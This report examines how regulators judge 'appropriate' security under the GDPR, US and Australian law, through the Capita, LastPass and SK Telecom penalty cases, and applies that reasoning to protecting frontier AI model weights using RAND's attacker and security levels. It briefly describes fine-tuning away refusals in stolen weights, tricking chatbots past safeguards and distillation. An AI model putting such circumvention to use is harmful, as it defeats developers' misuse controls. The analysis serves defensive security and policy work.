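# How regulators have judged whether security was appropriate, and what that means for protecting AI model weights

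## What is "appropriate" security, and what has to be protected in an AI model?

Many laws require organisations to protect the information they hold but don't list the measures they must take. European Union and United Kingdom data protection law requires "appropriate" security. Australian privacy law requires "reasonable" steps, and the United States has a general ban on unfair commercial practices, which its consumer regulator applies to poor security. A regulator or court must then decide whether a particular organisation met the standard, usually after a breach.

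Most of these decisions concern personal data, such as customer records. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also hold model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what an AI model does. Frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, may have dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could cause large-scale harm if misused, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anyone who copies such a model's weights also acquires its capabilities, so the appropriate level of security matters to far more people than the developer and its customers.

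### The wording of the legal tests

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs personal data in the EU, and the UK kept its own version after leaving. Under the basic principle in Article 5(1)(f), organisations must process personal data "in a manner that ensures appropriate security". This covers both deliberate intrusion and accidental loss.

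Article 32 describes how to arrive at the right level. It binds controllers, which decide why and how to use the data, and processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. Both must adopt technical and organisational measures that provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk". In choosing those measures they must take into account:

- the state of the art, meaning the protective measures known and available at the time
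- what the measures cost to implement
- the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing
- how likely and how severe the risk is for people's rights and freedoms.

The EU's original *Article 32 Security of processing* and the current UK text give these factors in the same words. The more likely and severe the harm, the more security an organisation owes. Cost can lower that level, since a very expensive measure may be out of proportion to a small risk. The state of the art can lower or raise it, because nobody has to install a protection that does not exist yet, but a measure that was unusual five years ago may be standard today. Proportionality reasoning means weighing likely harm against the cost and availability of the measures that would reduce it, and Article 32 gives no formula for doing so.

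The risk that counts is the risk to "natural persons", while the organisation bears the cost of implementation. A company must therefore spend its own money to reduce external harm, meaning the harm its security failures cause to others.

Article 32 also gives examples of measures, including encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular security testing. The words "as appropriate" qualify the whole list, so even encryption is not compulsory in every case. In its *Penalty Notice* (2025) to the outsourcing company Capita, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reads the law as requiring measures that make processing secure and enable the controller to demonstrate that it is secure.

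The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, uses a test with a different structure. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), which Congress added in 1994, the FTC may declare a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the injury outweighs any benefits to consumers or to competition. The provision, as published on govinfo, does not mention security.

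Article 32 imposes a duty on the organisation, whereas the American provision limits the regulator's authority to cases where it can show all three conditions. Organisations' costs count directly under Article 32, but under the American provision a saving on security counts only so far as it benefits consumers or competition. The phrase "likely to cause" allows the FTC to act before anyone has suffered harm, though courts have addressed how likely the harm must be.

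Australian Privacy Principle 11 requires an organisation to take steps that are "reasonable in the circumstances" to protect personal information. *Chapter 11 APP 11 Security of personal information*, guidance from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), lists circumstances that largely match the European factors: the amount and sensitivity of the information, the possible consequences for the individual, and the time and cost of a measure. It adds the organisation's size and resources. Under the guidance, inconvenience or expense excuses an organisation from taking a step only if the burden is excessive in all the circumstances. The OAIC's *Guide to securing personal information* explains that, for information held after 11 December 2024, the principle also specifies that reasonable steps include technical and organisational measures, the same terms Article 32 uses.

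### Conduct or result, standard or rule

None of these tests requires an organisation to prevent every breach. In European law, appropriate security is what lawyers call a duty of conduct, as opposed to a duty of result. A doctor has a duty of conduct, which is to treat patients competently without promising a cure, whereas a carrier that agrees to deliver a parcel has failed if it does not arrive, however careful the driver was. The word "ensures" in Article 5(1)(f) can mislead, because the organisation must ensure only that its security is appropriate, and a sufficiently capable attacker can still defeat appropriate security. The American test differs slightly because the FTC must show actual or likely injury, but a breach does not by itself satisfy the test's other two conditions.

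A successful attack therefore does not prove a violation. An Advocate General, an official who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took this view in a case about a 2019 attack on Bulgaria's tax agency (summarised in Digital Watch's *Advocate General of the EU Court of Justice provides opinion*). An organisation with poor security also violates Article 32 even if no attacker has noticed the weakness.

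Mondaq's *Part 3 security of personal information* describes two Australian cases that show what a tribunal looks at when it judges conduct. In the first, a former student asked a school for records that had gone missing through unauthorised access. The school had pin codes and an alarm, and had gradually upgraded its systems, but the tribunal found its safeguards unreasonable because the upgrade had been slow, not simply because the records were gone. The second case was a complaint about a counselling note at a technical college. The tribunal found that the college had taken reasonable measures, including a code of conduct that required staff to keep information secure.

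Legal theorists draw a second distinction, between standards and rules. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule because the legislator fixes its content in advance, and a driver can check compliance on the dashboard. A duty to drive with due care is a standard because what it requires is decided afterwards, for the particular road and weather. "Appropriate" and "reasonable" are standards. A rule on password length would be easier to follow and enforce, but attackers adapt, and an organisation could comply fully and remain insecure.

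A legal standard such as "appropriate" security is less certain than a fixed rule. Capita accepted that it had failed to apply appropriate security measures before a 2023 attack but also argued, according to the ICO, that the legal regime lacked certainty. Article 32 reduces the uncertainty somewhat by letting an organisation point to an approved code of conduct or certification as a means of demonstrating compliance. Published guidance and technical standards also usually show what the state of the art was at the time. These make a finding easier to predict, but they do not turn the legal standard into a fixed rule.

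### What model weights are, and why a theft is permanent

A modern AI model has an architecture, which is the structure of the calculation it performs, and weights, which are the numbers used in that calculation. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on protecting the weights because everything expensive about a model goes into them: the training data, the computing power and the refinements to the training method. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

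A thief avoids nearly all of this expense. According to RAND, someone who holds the weights needs only two more things, the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Running a model was already cheap in 2024, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts stolen weights with stolen know-how, such as a better training method. A weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", while know-how may be worth more in the long run but is useful only to someone with the data, computing power and engineers to apply it.

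Many of the developer's safeguards do not come with a copy of the weights. People ordinarily use a model by sending text to the developer's servers through a website or an application programming interface (API) and receiving text back, so the weights never leave the servers. The developer can screen requests, keep logs and close the account of anyone who appears to be planning an attack. Someone with a copy of the weights runs the model on their own or rented machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that when developers publish a model's weights, local use protects the user's confidentiality but also limits anyone's capacity to monitor misuse. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. A copy of the weights retains this training, but whoever holds the copy can weaken the refusals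 with further training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes both weaknesses in openly released models.

The developer also cannot take stolen weights back. The thief has a complete copy, the original stays where it was, and further copies cost almost nothing to make. A thief could make recovery even harder by sharing the weights over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer protocol whose design, as the NTIA notes, prevents any one party from controlling distribution. The French company Mistral AI chose to release its Mixtral 8x7b model this way. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

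Some remedies for an ordinary data breach are not available when model weights are stolen. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, and a company can restore deleted files from a backup, an ability that Article 32 lists. A backup does not help a developer who still has the weights when the problem is that someone else has them too. Article 32 protects personal data, so it does not apply to weights merely because they are valuable or dangerous. The EU's AI Act separately requires "adequate" protection for certain models.

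Some properties of weights help the defender. They are large, running to terabytes for frontier models in 2024, so an unusual transfer is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document. Most people who work with a model need its outputs, not the whole file, so a developer can put a copy-resistant interface between staff and weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that weights, unlike know-how, can be kept in one place as a discrete digital object. But customers expect a commercial model to be online at all times, so a developer cannot simply keep it offline. RAND also identified five settings in which weights need protection, from training and research to installations on a customer's own premises. A thief who finds a forgotten copy in a less secure place does not have to get past the security around the others.

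Stealing weights is different from misusing a model through its normal interface. A criminal who tricks a chatbot into helping with an attack temporarily gets past the safeguards, but the developer keeps the weights and can fix the fault or withdraw access. RAND left misuse of legitimate APIs outside the scope of its study. Distillation is close to the boundary between theft and misuse, because someone collects a model's outputs in bulk and trains another model to imitate them, gaining some of its abilities without access to the weight file. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes out, from one model to another, which could make distilling a rival cheaper. RAND did include distillation among its methods of attack, because its study covered the mimicry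 of weights as well as their theft.

### RAND's classes of attacker and security levels

How well a developer protects its weights depends on who is attacking. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 methods that an attacker might use to obtain weights. These range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the building. Some use cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access available for one operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop attackers of that class.

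| Security level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication for staff accounts |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with sensitive access | Staff reach the weights only through an interface that hinders copying |
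| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state-level infrastructure | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

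The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3. The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL3 is the first level to address insiders, although RAND considered them among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The scale was still in use in July 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions and renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5 to separate weight security from a parallel scale for know-how.

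RAND hedged its definitions. A system at SL1 to SL3 can "likely" thwart the relevant attackers, and one at SL4 can "likely" thwart "most" of their standard operations. For SL5, RAND wrote only that one "could plausibly" claim as much. Its estimates of what each class can do also concern a single operation, and it warned that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If 50 independent attempts each had a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. According to RAND, the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

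RAND placed its scale nearer to rules than to standards, for a reason that also applies to words like "appropriate". General security frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements. That may be sensible where an organisation mainly protects its own economic interests, but organisations can end up with very different ideas of what good security requires, and this becomes a problem when a failure would harm society at large. RAND acknowledged that a fixed list may also draw attention away from an organisation's particular weaknesses. It therefore presented the measures at each level as benchmarks to inform security teams, and said explicitly that they were not a compliance regime.

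RAND's security levels match measures to the attackers those measures would probably stop, but they don't determine which attackers a given model needs protection from. A regulator applying Article 32's reasoning to weights would first have to choose those attackers, based on the likelihood and severity of the harm, and then ask whether the necessary measures were available at a proportionate cost. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

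## How did the UK regulator decide that Capita's security was not appropriate?

Article 32 gives no formula for weighing its factors, so we can see how regulators weigh them only in decisions about particular organisations. The ICO's decision of 15 October 2025 to fine Capita £14 million is a good example. In its penalty notice, the document that imposes the fine and gives the reasons for it, the ICO went through the Article 32 factors twice, once for each failing it found, and answered Capita's objections at length.

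Capita runs services such as pensions administration for government bodies and private companies, and had revenue of about £2.4 billion in 2024. The ICO fined two companies in the group. Capita plc, the parent, was the controller of data mainly about its own employees. Capita Pension Solutions Limited (CPSL) was a processor that handled data for more than 600 pension schemes. The same security measures covered both companies, so most of the ICO's reasoning applies to both. The ICO made its findings on the balance of probabilities, meaning it had to consider each one more likely than not to be true.

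### The attack

At 07:52 on 22 March 2023, an employee's device downloaded a malicious file, probably without the employee noticing. Capita never established exactly how the download happened. According to the ICO, the attacker then installed Qakbot, which steals passwords, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that real attackers also use to control machines remotely. Capita's security software raised a high-priority alert at 08:00. At 12:21, about four and a half hours after getting in, the attacker logged on with a domain administrator account, one of the most powerful kinds of account on a company network.

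Capita's security staff did not isolate the infected device until 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the alert, although their target was one hour. By then the attacker had a foothold elsewhere and no longer needed the device. The attacker then gained some control of eight domains, which are separately administered parts of the network, and copied nearly a terabyte of data on 29 and 30 March. On 31 March the attacker deployed ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment, and reset the passwords of 59,359 accounts.

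The stolen data concerned 6,656,037 people. It included bank details and passport scans, and for some people health information or criminal record checks.

The ICO found that Capita had failed to stop an intruder from moving through its network and gaining more powerful permissions, and had failed to respond effectively to security alerts. In keeping with a duty of conduct, the ICO looked at what Capita had done to limit the consequences of the original infection, and did not fault it for the infection itself.

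### Movement through the network

Capita's network used Active Directory, a Microsoft service that controls who can log on to which machines. When an account logs on to a device, the device keeps a scrambled form of the account's password, called a hash, in its memory. An intruder who controls the device can copy the hash and either use it to log on directly or work out the password from it. Someone who takes over an ordinary laptop may therefore be able to take over the account of any administrator who has logged on to it. Investigators had found traces of password theft, so the ICO found that the attacker had probably obtained the administrator account this way, although Capita could not confirm it.

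One defence is tiering, which divides accounts and machines into layers and makes each administrator's credentials valid in only one layer. Another is privileged access management, which grants administrator rights for a limited time and with oversight. Capita had neither, though it was developing a trial version of an access management tool. It kept records of its powerful accounts and reviewed them every quarter, but it had no other specific technical controls on those accounts.

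The ICO relied on published guidance to establish the state of the art. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, had recommended tiering in February 2018 and again in September 2020, and Microsoft had published similar advice. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), whose list of controls many companies follow, called for limits on administrator privileges and an outside security test at least once a year. Capita was accredited under ISO 27001, an international standard that called for prompt action on technical weaknesses. The ICO concluded that many suitable solutions were available and that Capita had used none.

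Unlike RAND, the ICO started with measures that authorities already recommended and did not specify which attackers Capita had to withstand. It also did not make any one measure compulsory. It faulted Capita for lacking tiering and access management "or equivalent", so another measure that restricted attackers' movement equally well could have satisfied the duty.

The ICO dated this infringement from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, so in its view Capita had been violating the law for almost five years before the attack.

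The ICO accepted that introducing these measures across a large network was complex and potentially expensive. It called the burden significant but said that this had to be balanced against the security benefits and the risk to people if attackers could move freely. It added that a company with Capita's size and resources should do more than a smaller one. Capita had supplied a planning document that set out the costs of access management, but the ICO weighed costs and benefits only qualitatively. It did not estimate the probability of an attack, how far tiering would have reduced that probability, or the value of the harm avoided. A reader therefore can't tell how expensive tiering would have had to be before Capita could reasonably leave it out.

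The ICO held Capita to an even higher standard because of the nature and scale of the data. Capita administered 2.1 million pensions a month, and eight of the nine affected business units held special category data, the legal term for especially sensitive information such as health, ethnic origin or political beliefs. The ICO found no evidence that the processing was high risk in itself, but it considered that the volume of data called for robust security and that, without such security, the processing was likely to put people at high risk.

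### The warnings from Capita's own tests

The most damaging evidence came from Capita's penetration tests, in which a company has specialists attack its systems to find weaknesses. Testers reported on 2 August 2022, 11 January 2023 and 13 February 2023 that domain administrators could log on to ordinary servers. The February test repeated the August one to check whether Capita had fixed the problem, and found that it had not. The reports explained how an intruder could steal an administrator's password hash from such a server, and recommended tiered accounts. Capita later confirmed to the ICO that the methods in the reports were similar to those the attacker used.

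The January report rated the weakness as high risk. Capita fixed it in the business unit concerned on 22 March 2023, the day the attack began. The weakness in the February report had still not been fixed.

These reports made the ICO's case much easier because they showed what Capita's own testers had told the company, not just what a careful company should have known from general guidance. The ICO concluded that Capita knew about the weakness, or should have known, from August 2022 at the latest, seven months before the attack.

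Capita replied that it was committed to testing, and it had carried out 139 penetration tests between March 2022 and March 2023. But none of the systems affected by the attack had met its criteria for a test. The ICO objected that Capita had not considered how sensitive the data was when it chose what to test, and treated this as a separate failure to assess risk under Article 32(2). It also found no evidence that anyone had ever tested the systems the attacker took personal data from. The ICO's public statement, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), differs slightly, describing systems with millions of records that Capita tested when they were commissioned and never again.

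Capita also argued that it could not analyse all its test reports together because its business units operated separately. But its own security policy required the units to send their reports to a central security office, which would record the weaknesses and track repairs. The ICO accepted that testing every system might be impractical, but reasoned that this made it more important to share the results of the tests Capita did run. Capita could therefore have complied by either testing the systems that held large amounts of sensitive data or applying the lessons from other tests to those systems.

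### Response to alerts

The guidance on alerts was less specific. CIS, ISO, the NCSC and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) all stressed responding quickly or in good time, but the ICO acknowledged that no standard set precise times. It needed another benchmark, and the obvious one was Capita's own target of responding to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour.

The ICO checked whether this target was reasonable by comparing it with those of 16 other companies that sold security monitoring through a government marketplace. Their targets for similar alerts ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour. The ICO also found that isolating the device within about four hours, the time the attacker had needed to gain administrator rights, would probably have confined the attack to one machine.

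Capita objected that the one-hour target was internal and created no legal or contractual obligation. It said it had set the target high to improve performance. The ICO answered that compliance depends on how an organisation implements its measures, so both internal targets and common industry practice are relevant.

Capita's objection has some merit, because companies have a reason to set easier targets if missing one can help to prove a violation. But the 58 hours Capita took would have missed even the slowest target in the ICO's comparison by more than two days, so the finding about this alert does not depend on how ambitious Capita's own target was. The duration of the infringement depends more on Capita's targets, because the ICO dated the failure from 1 September 2022 on the basis that Capita's records showed it missing them from then on.

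From November 2022 to March 2023, Capita met the one-hour target for between 19% and 29% of high-priority alerts each month. It blamed the delay in March on an unusually large number of alerts. High-priority alerts had doubled from the average of the previous six months, but Capita had performed even worse in December and January, when there were fewer. On the morning of the attack, there were no competing alerts of the highest priority.

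Staffing was a more likely explanation. Capita often had only one analyst on each shift in its security operations centre, the team that monitors and responds to alerts. The ICO considered three typical for a company of its size. Capita's managers already knew about the problem and had made a case for more investment in September 2022, which Capita included in a security plan in January 2023.

Capita also disputed that it had done nothing for 58 hours, noting that its software had automatically stopped the malicious process. The ICO pointed out that Capita had not mentioned this in its earlier answers, and that the process had run long enough to install Qakbot and Cobalt Strike. Isolating the device still required a person. The ICO therefore used the phrase "no effective response", which allows for the automatic action but gives it little weight.

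The ICO again discussed cost only briefly. It did not see why a company of Capita's size had so few analysts when it was missing its targets so badly. Capita more than doubled the number of analysts after the attack, so the ICO was satisfied that the company could have done so sooner and at reasonable expense.

The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) used the decision to draw practical lessons about staffing security roles, acting on penetration tests and following one's own policies. All of these concern problems Capita had already identified or rules it had already adopted. A company that tests its systems and sets targets creates evidence that a regulator can later use against it. But doing neither would not protect it, because Article 32 lists regular testing among its measures, and the ICO found that Capita had fallen short on testing too.

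### How much of this was hindsight?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event has happened, how predictable it was. A regulator investigating a breach is especially prone to it because the regulator knows which weakness the attacker used, while the company had to decide which of many possible weaknesses to address without knowing which one an attacker would use.

The risk is clearest in the ICO's reasoning about tiering. During the recovery from the attack, Capita and Microsoft ran a Microsoft script called CLAW, which sets up the foundations of tiering. The ICO treated this as evidence that Capita could and should have introduced tiering before the attack. It found "no practical reason" for the delay.

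The script shows that the first steps were technically possible, but it is weaker evidence that they would have been proportionate before the attack. When the script was run afterwards, Capita's systems were already disrupted and Microsoft's specialists were at work. In an ordinary month, the same change would have competed with other projects and might have interrupted services to clients. The script also provided only the foundations, and Capita's wider access management project was still unfinished in April 2024, more than a year after the attack. That supports the ICO's description of the work as complex.

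The inference about staffing is weaker still. The ICO quoted a March 2024 review that found Capita often had only one analyst per shift until November 2023, about eight months after the attack. Capita also failed to meet its targets for any level of alert in the six months that followed. If hiring took that long when the need was obvious, Capita's later success hardly shows that it could have fixed the problem quickly before March 2023. The better evidence is that managers asked for the money in September 2022 and Capita approved it by January 2023, so it had judged the expense worthwhile before it knew about any attack.

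The ICO also thought that Capita's software should have raised the alert to the highest priority when it detected Qakbot and Cobalt Strike, because attackers often use them before deploying ransomware. Capita said it had not connected the original file with Qakbot at the time. The ICO relied partly on the software maker's product sheet to judge what a properly configured system would have done, but a product sheet is a poor guide to how software performs in a busy company. The ICO could have reached its finding without this argument, since the alert's existing priority already called for a response within an hour.

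The NCSC's 2018 guidance, the penetration test reports, the missed targets and the request for more staff are enough to support both findings without relying on later events. But the most concrete support for the judgement about the cost of tiering comes from what Capita did or learned after the attack began.

The ICO also did not compare this weakness with others that Capita might have fixed first. Capita's 139 tests presumably produced many other warnings, but the ICO had requested only the three most recent reports. Two of those three contained the same warning, which does suggest that it was prominent.

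### How the ICO calculated the fine

The ICO calculates fines in five steps, which it adopted in March 2024. Its *Calculation of the appropriate amount of the fine* describes the approach as "not intended to be mechanistic", and the Capita case shows that the steps leave much to judgement.

The ICO's calculation of a fine starts from the legal maximum. For large companies, this is 4% of worldwide annual turnover for violating a basic principle such as Article 5(1)(f), and 2% for violating Article 32. The basic principle applies to controllers, so Capita plc faced the higher maximum and CPSL, as a processor, the lower one. Capita called this perverse because the same security failings led to both fines. The ICO replied that the law sets the two maximums and gives controllers greater responsibility.

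| Stage | Capita plc | CPSL |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | £96.9 million | £48.4 million |
| Step 1: seriousness | 40% of the maximum | 65% of the maximum |
| Step 2: adjustment for turnover | None | None |
| Step 3: starting point | £38.7 million | £31.5 million |
| Step 4: aggravating and mitigating factors | £32.9 million | £25.2 million |
| Step 5: effective, proportionate and dissuasive | £11.5 million | £8.8 million |
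| After settlement | £8 million | £6 million |

In the first step, the ICO placed both infringements in its most serious category, for which the starting point for a fine is between 20% and 100% of the maximum, according to JD Supra. The ICO gave CPSL the higher percentage mainly because the attacker took data on 5,741,544 people from it, compared with 213,887 from Capita plc as a controller. The second step changed nothing, because the maximum for a company this large already reflects its turnover.

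Seriousness also depends on whether an infringement was intentional or negligent. Under the ICO's *Data Protection Fining Guidance*, continuing conduct despite advice about the risks, or disregarding internal policies, may indicate intention. Capita had left a reported weakness open, and the ICO wrote that this suggested Capita had decided to accept the risk. The ICO still classified the infringements as negligent. The guidance defines intention as knowing that one's conduct probably breaks the law, and a company can know about a weakness without believing that leaving it open is unlawful.

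The ICO accepted that there was no evidence of significant actual harm, so it relied largely on potential harm. Capita argued that the stolen files were too disorganised to be useful, since its own experts had needed seven months and up to 147 full-time workers to sort them. The ICO answered that a thief could exploit some people's data without identifying everyone in the files. Capita also said that a state had sponsored the attack, but the ICO observed that such an attacker would have more resources to extract usable data. The ICO also held that the risk could last indefinitely because nobody can be sure that a thief has stopped using a copy, which is also true of stolen model weights.

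In the fourth step, the ICO reduced both fines by 20% because Capita had offered 12 months of credit monitoring, paid specialists to watch for the data online, engaged with other authorities and admitted liability. Capita received no credit for reporting the breach on time, because the law required this. The ICO also treated most of Capita's security improvements as neutral, so changes that had helped to prove the infringement did little to reduce the fines. It added 5% to Capita plc's fine because the parent company was responsible for security across the group. It added nothing for money that Capita had saved by underinvesting, although its guidance allows for this.

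The fifth step made the biggest difference. After four steps the two fines came to £58.1 million. The ICO considered this disproportionate and reduced each fine by about 65%, which removed £37.8 million in total. Its reasons were that both fines arose from the same facts and would fall on the same group, that Capita had low profit margins and had admitted liability, and that the ICO has a duty to consider economic growth. It did not say how much weight it gave each reason. The percentages in the earlier steps therefore make the calculation look more precise than it was, because so much of the total depended on this one judgement.

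In April 2025, the ICO proposed fines of £25 million and £20 million. Capita's written arguments in June did not persuade it to drop either fine, but by the end of the fifth step the total had fallen from £45 million to £20.3 million. A settlement on 10 October cut the total by about another 31%, to £14 million. Capita's admission of liability counted towards the reductions in the fourth and fifth steps and was also part of the settlement.

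The ICO had no published discount rates for settlement at the time. It proposed some on 31 October 2025 in a draft of its *Data protection enforcement procedural guidance* (2025). According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO consults on discounts for early settlement*, the maximum discount would be 40% for settling before the ICO announces its intention to fine, 30% before the company makes its written arguments, and 20% after that. Capita settled more than three months after making its arguments and still received a discount of more than 20%.

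The final fine was about 0.6% of Capita's annual revenue, or £2.10 for each person whose data the attacker took. The ICO has since used the same steps to set a much smaller penalty. Mondaq reports that the ICO fined South Staffordshire £963,900, starting from 15% of the £17.5 million maximum.

### An admission instead of an appeal

Capita had already conceded the violation in its written arguments of June 2025. It complained about legal certainty, partly because the ICO was applying fining guidance from March 2024 to an attack in March 2023. The ICO replied that the statutory basis for fines had not changed since 2018 and that the guidance only explained how it would use its powers. As part of the settlement, Capita made full admissions and agreed not to appeal.

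Capita settled, so no tribunal has tested the ICO's reasoning. An appeal would have gone to the First-tier Tribunal, which could have overturned the fine or substituted its own decision. The tribunal might have examined the use of internal targets, the lack of figures for cost and risk, or the inference from measures introduced after the attack. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the decision "a detailed roadmap" for large companies. The decision is a good guide to what the ICO expects, but a tribunal hearing another company's appeal could still disagree.

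## What failures have other regulators found inappropriate?

Authorities in the UK, Ireland, France, Australia, Singapore and South Korea have applied similar laws to other organisations, and some of the reasoning in the Capita decision recurs in those cases. The LastPass and SK Telecom cases are the closest parallels to model weights. In both, a small store of secrets gave access to much more, just as one weight file gives access to everything a model can do.

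### LastPass and the key in four employees' vaults

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores a customer's passwords in an encrypted "vault". The customer opens the vault with a master password that LastPass never receives, so the company cannot read the passwords inside. The ICO fined the company £1,228,283 for weaknesses that helped an attacker copy a backup of its customer database in 2022 (*Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited*, 2025).

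LastPass kept the backup on Amazon's cloud storage service. Reading it required an access key for the storage and an encryption key for the backup. LastPass stored the encryption key only in encrypted form, so a thief also needed a decryption key. Four senior engineers kept that decryption key in their own LastPass work vaults. The design was sensible because an attacker had to collect secrets from several places.

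In August 2022, the attacker took over a software developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories, which contained the backup's encryption key in encrypted form. LastPass received an alert about this on 11 August. The next day, the attacker broke into the home computer of one of the four senior engineers through a known flaw in Plex, a streaming program the engineer used privately. The attacker then installed a keylogger, which records what someone types, and captured the engineer's master password. These steps happened within days of each other, but the ICO could not confirm that one person or group carried out all of them.

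LastPass also used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The attacker got around it with a stolen cookie, a small file that marked the device as trusted. The engineer's vault held both missing keys.

LastPass did not yet know about this second intrusion. It replaced its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August but believed the backup's encryption key was still safe, because the decryption key was stored elsewhere. On 20 August the attacker exported the contents of the engineer's vault, and the copying continued until 22 September. Amazon's monitoring service raised an alert on 15 October. LastPass's security centre forwarded it to an email list made up almost entirely of staff at a sister company, and the wider security team did not learn of it until 2 November.

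The attacker obtained the email addresses of 1,631,410 people in the UK, and the names, phone numbers or postal addresses of some of them. The backup also contained the vaults of 1,216,107 people, still encrypted except for the URLs of the websites they used.

The ICO faulted LastPass for letting staff open their work vaults on personal devices, and for encouraging them to link their work and personal accounts so that one master password opened both. The ICO again relied on published guidance. The NCSC had warned that a compromised personal device could give an attacker fairly easy access to company data and saved credentials. In a 2019 guide for buyers of password managers, it had also advised that nobody should be able to reach work passwords from a home vault. LastPass itself sold password managers, and since May 2019 it had promoted linked accounts to its business customers.

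The ICO cited no penetration test or internal report that had warned LastPass about either practice, so a company can violate Article 32 just by ignoring general guidance. It was enough for the ICO that company devices would have "significantly reduced" the risk and that separate accounts would have added a layer of protection. The ICO did not require proof that these measures would have stopped the attack. It accepted that company devices would not have removed the risk, since the developer in the first intrusion was using one. Separate accounts would only have forced the attacker to wait undetected until the engineer typed the work password.

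The ICO set a high standard because of what LastPass sells. It wrote that the company should have adopted "all appropriate and technically feasible" measures, which seems to give cost little weight. But it also accepted that LastPass could have restricted personal devices only for senior staff with access to the most important credentials. Four people held the decryption key, so this narrower measure would presumably have cost very little. The ICO gave no cost figure for either option.

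Despite these expectations, the ICO rated the infringements as low in seriousness. It gave LastPass credit for the encryption that kept the vaults unreadable and for its other security measures, took account of the sophistication of the attack, and saw no evidence of material harm to customers. It did not count the theft of the encrypted vaults when it assessed seriousness.

That last step is open to question. LastPass had warned customers that the thief might try to guess their master passwords, and someone with a copy of a vault can keep guessing for years. According to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT found that hackers stole $12.38 million from LastPass users over two days in December 2024. This is one investigator's attribution, and it doesn't establish that the money came from UK customers or that the thieves had opened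 stolen vaults. If the attribution is right, the harm came more than two years after the theft, so a regulator that relies on evidence of harm may decide before that evidence exists.

### SK Telecom and 26 million readable keys

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) found a much more basic failure in August 2025, when it fined the mobile operator SK Telecom 134.8 billion won, about $97 million. Every SIM card contains a secret authentication key, and the operator keeps a copy so its network can recognise the subscriber. Someone with the key may be able to clone the card. SK Telecom had stored 26,144,363 of these keys unencrypted, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025). Attackers took keys, phone numbers and other data belonging to 23,244,649 users.

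The attackers had entered the network in August 2021 and installed malicious software on several servers. They installed more in June 2022 and took the data on 18 April 2025. The regulator's findings, which TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach* quotes at length, describe how few obstacles the attackers met. SK Telecom ran its internet, management, core and internal networks as a single network. Its management servers could connect to the subscriber database, although they had no need to. These servers also held files of usernames and passwords in readable form. The database did not require a password. Most of the barriers that the LastPass attackers had to get around had no equivalent at SK Telecom.

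The PIPC had unusually good evidence of what SK Telecom could have done. SK Telecom knew that its two rivals encrypted their SIM keys, LG Uplus since 2011 and KT since 2014. This is good evidence about both the state of the art and cost, because two direct competitors of similar scale had found encryption workable and affordable. They had also adopted it long before the attack, so the evidence doesn't depend on hindsight.

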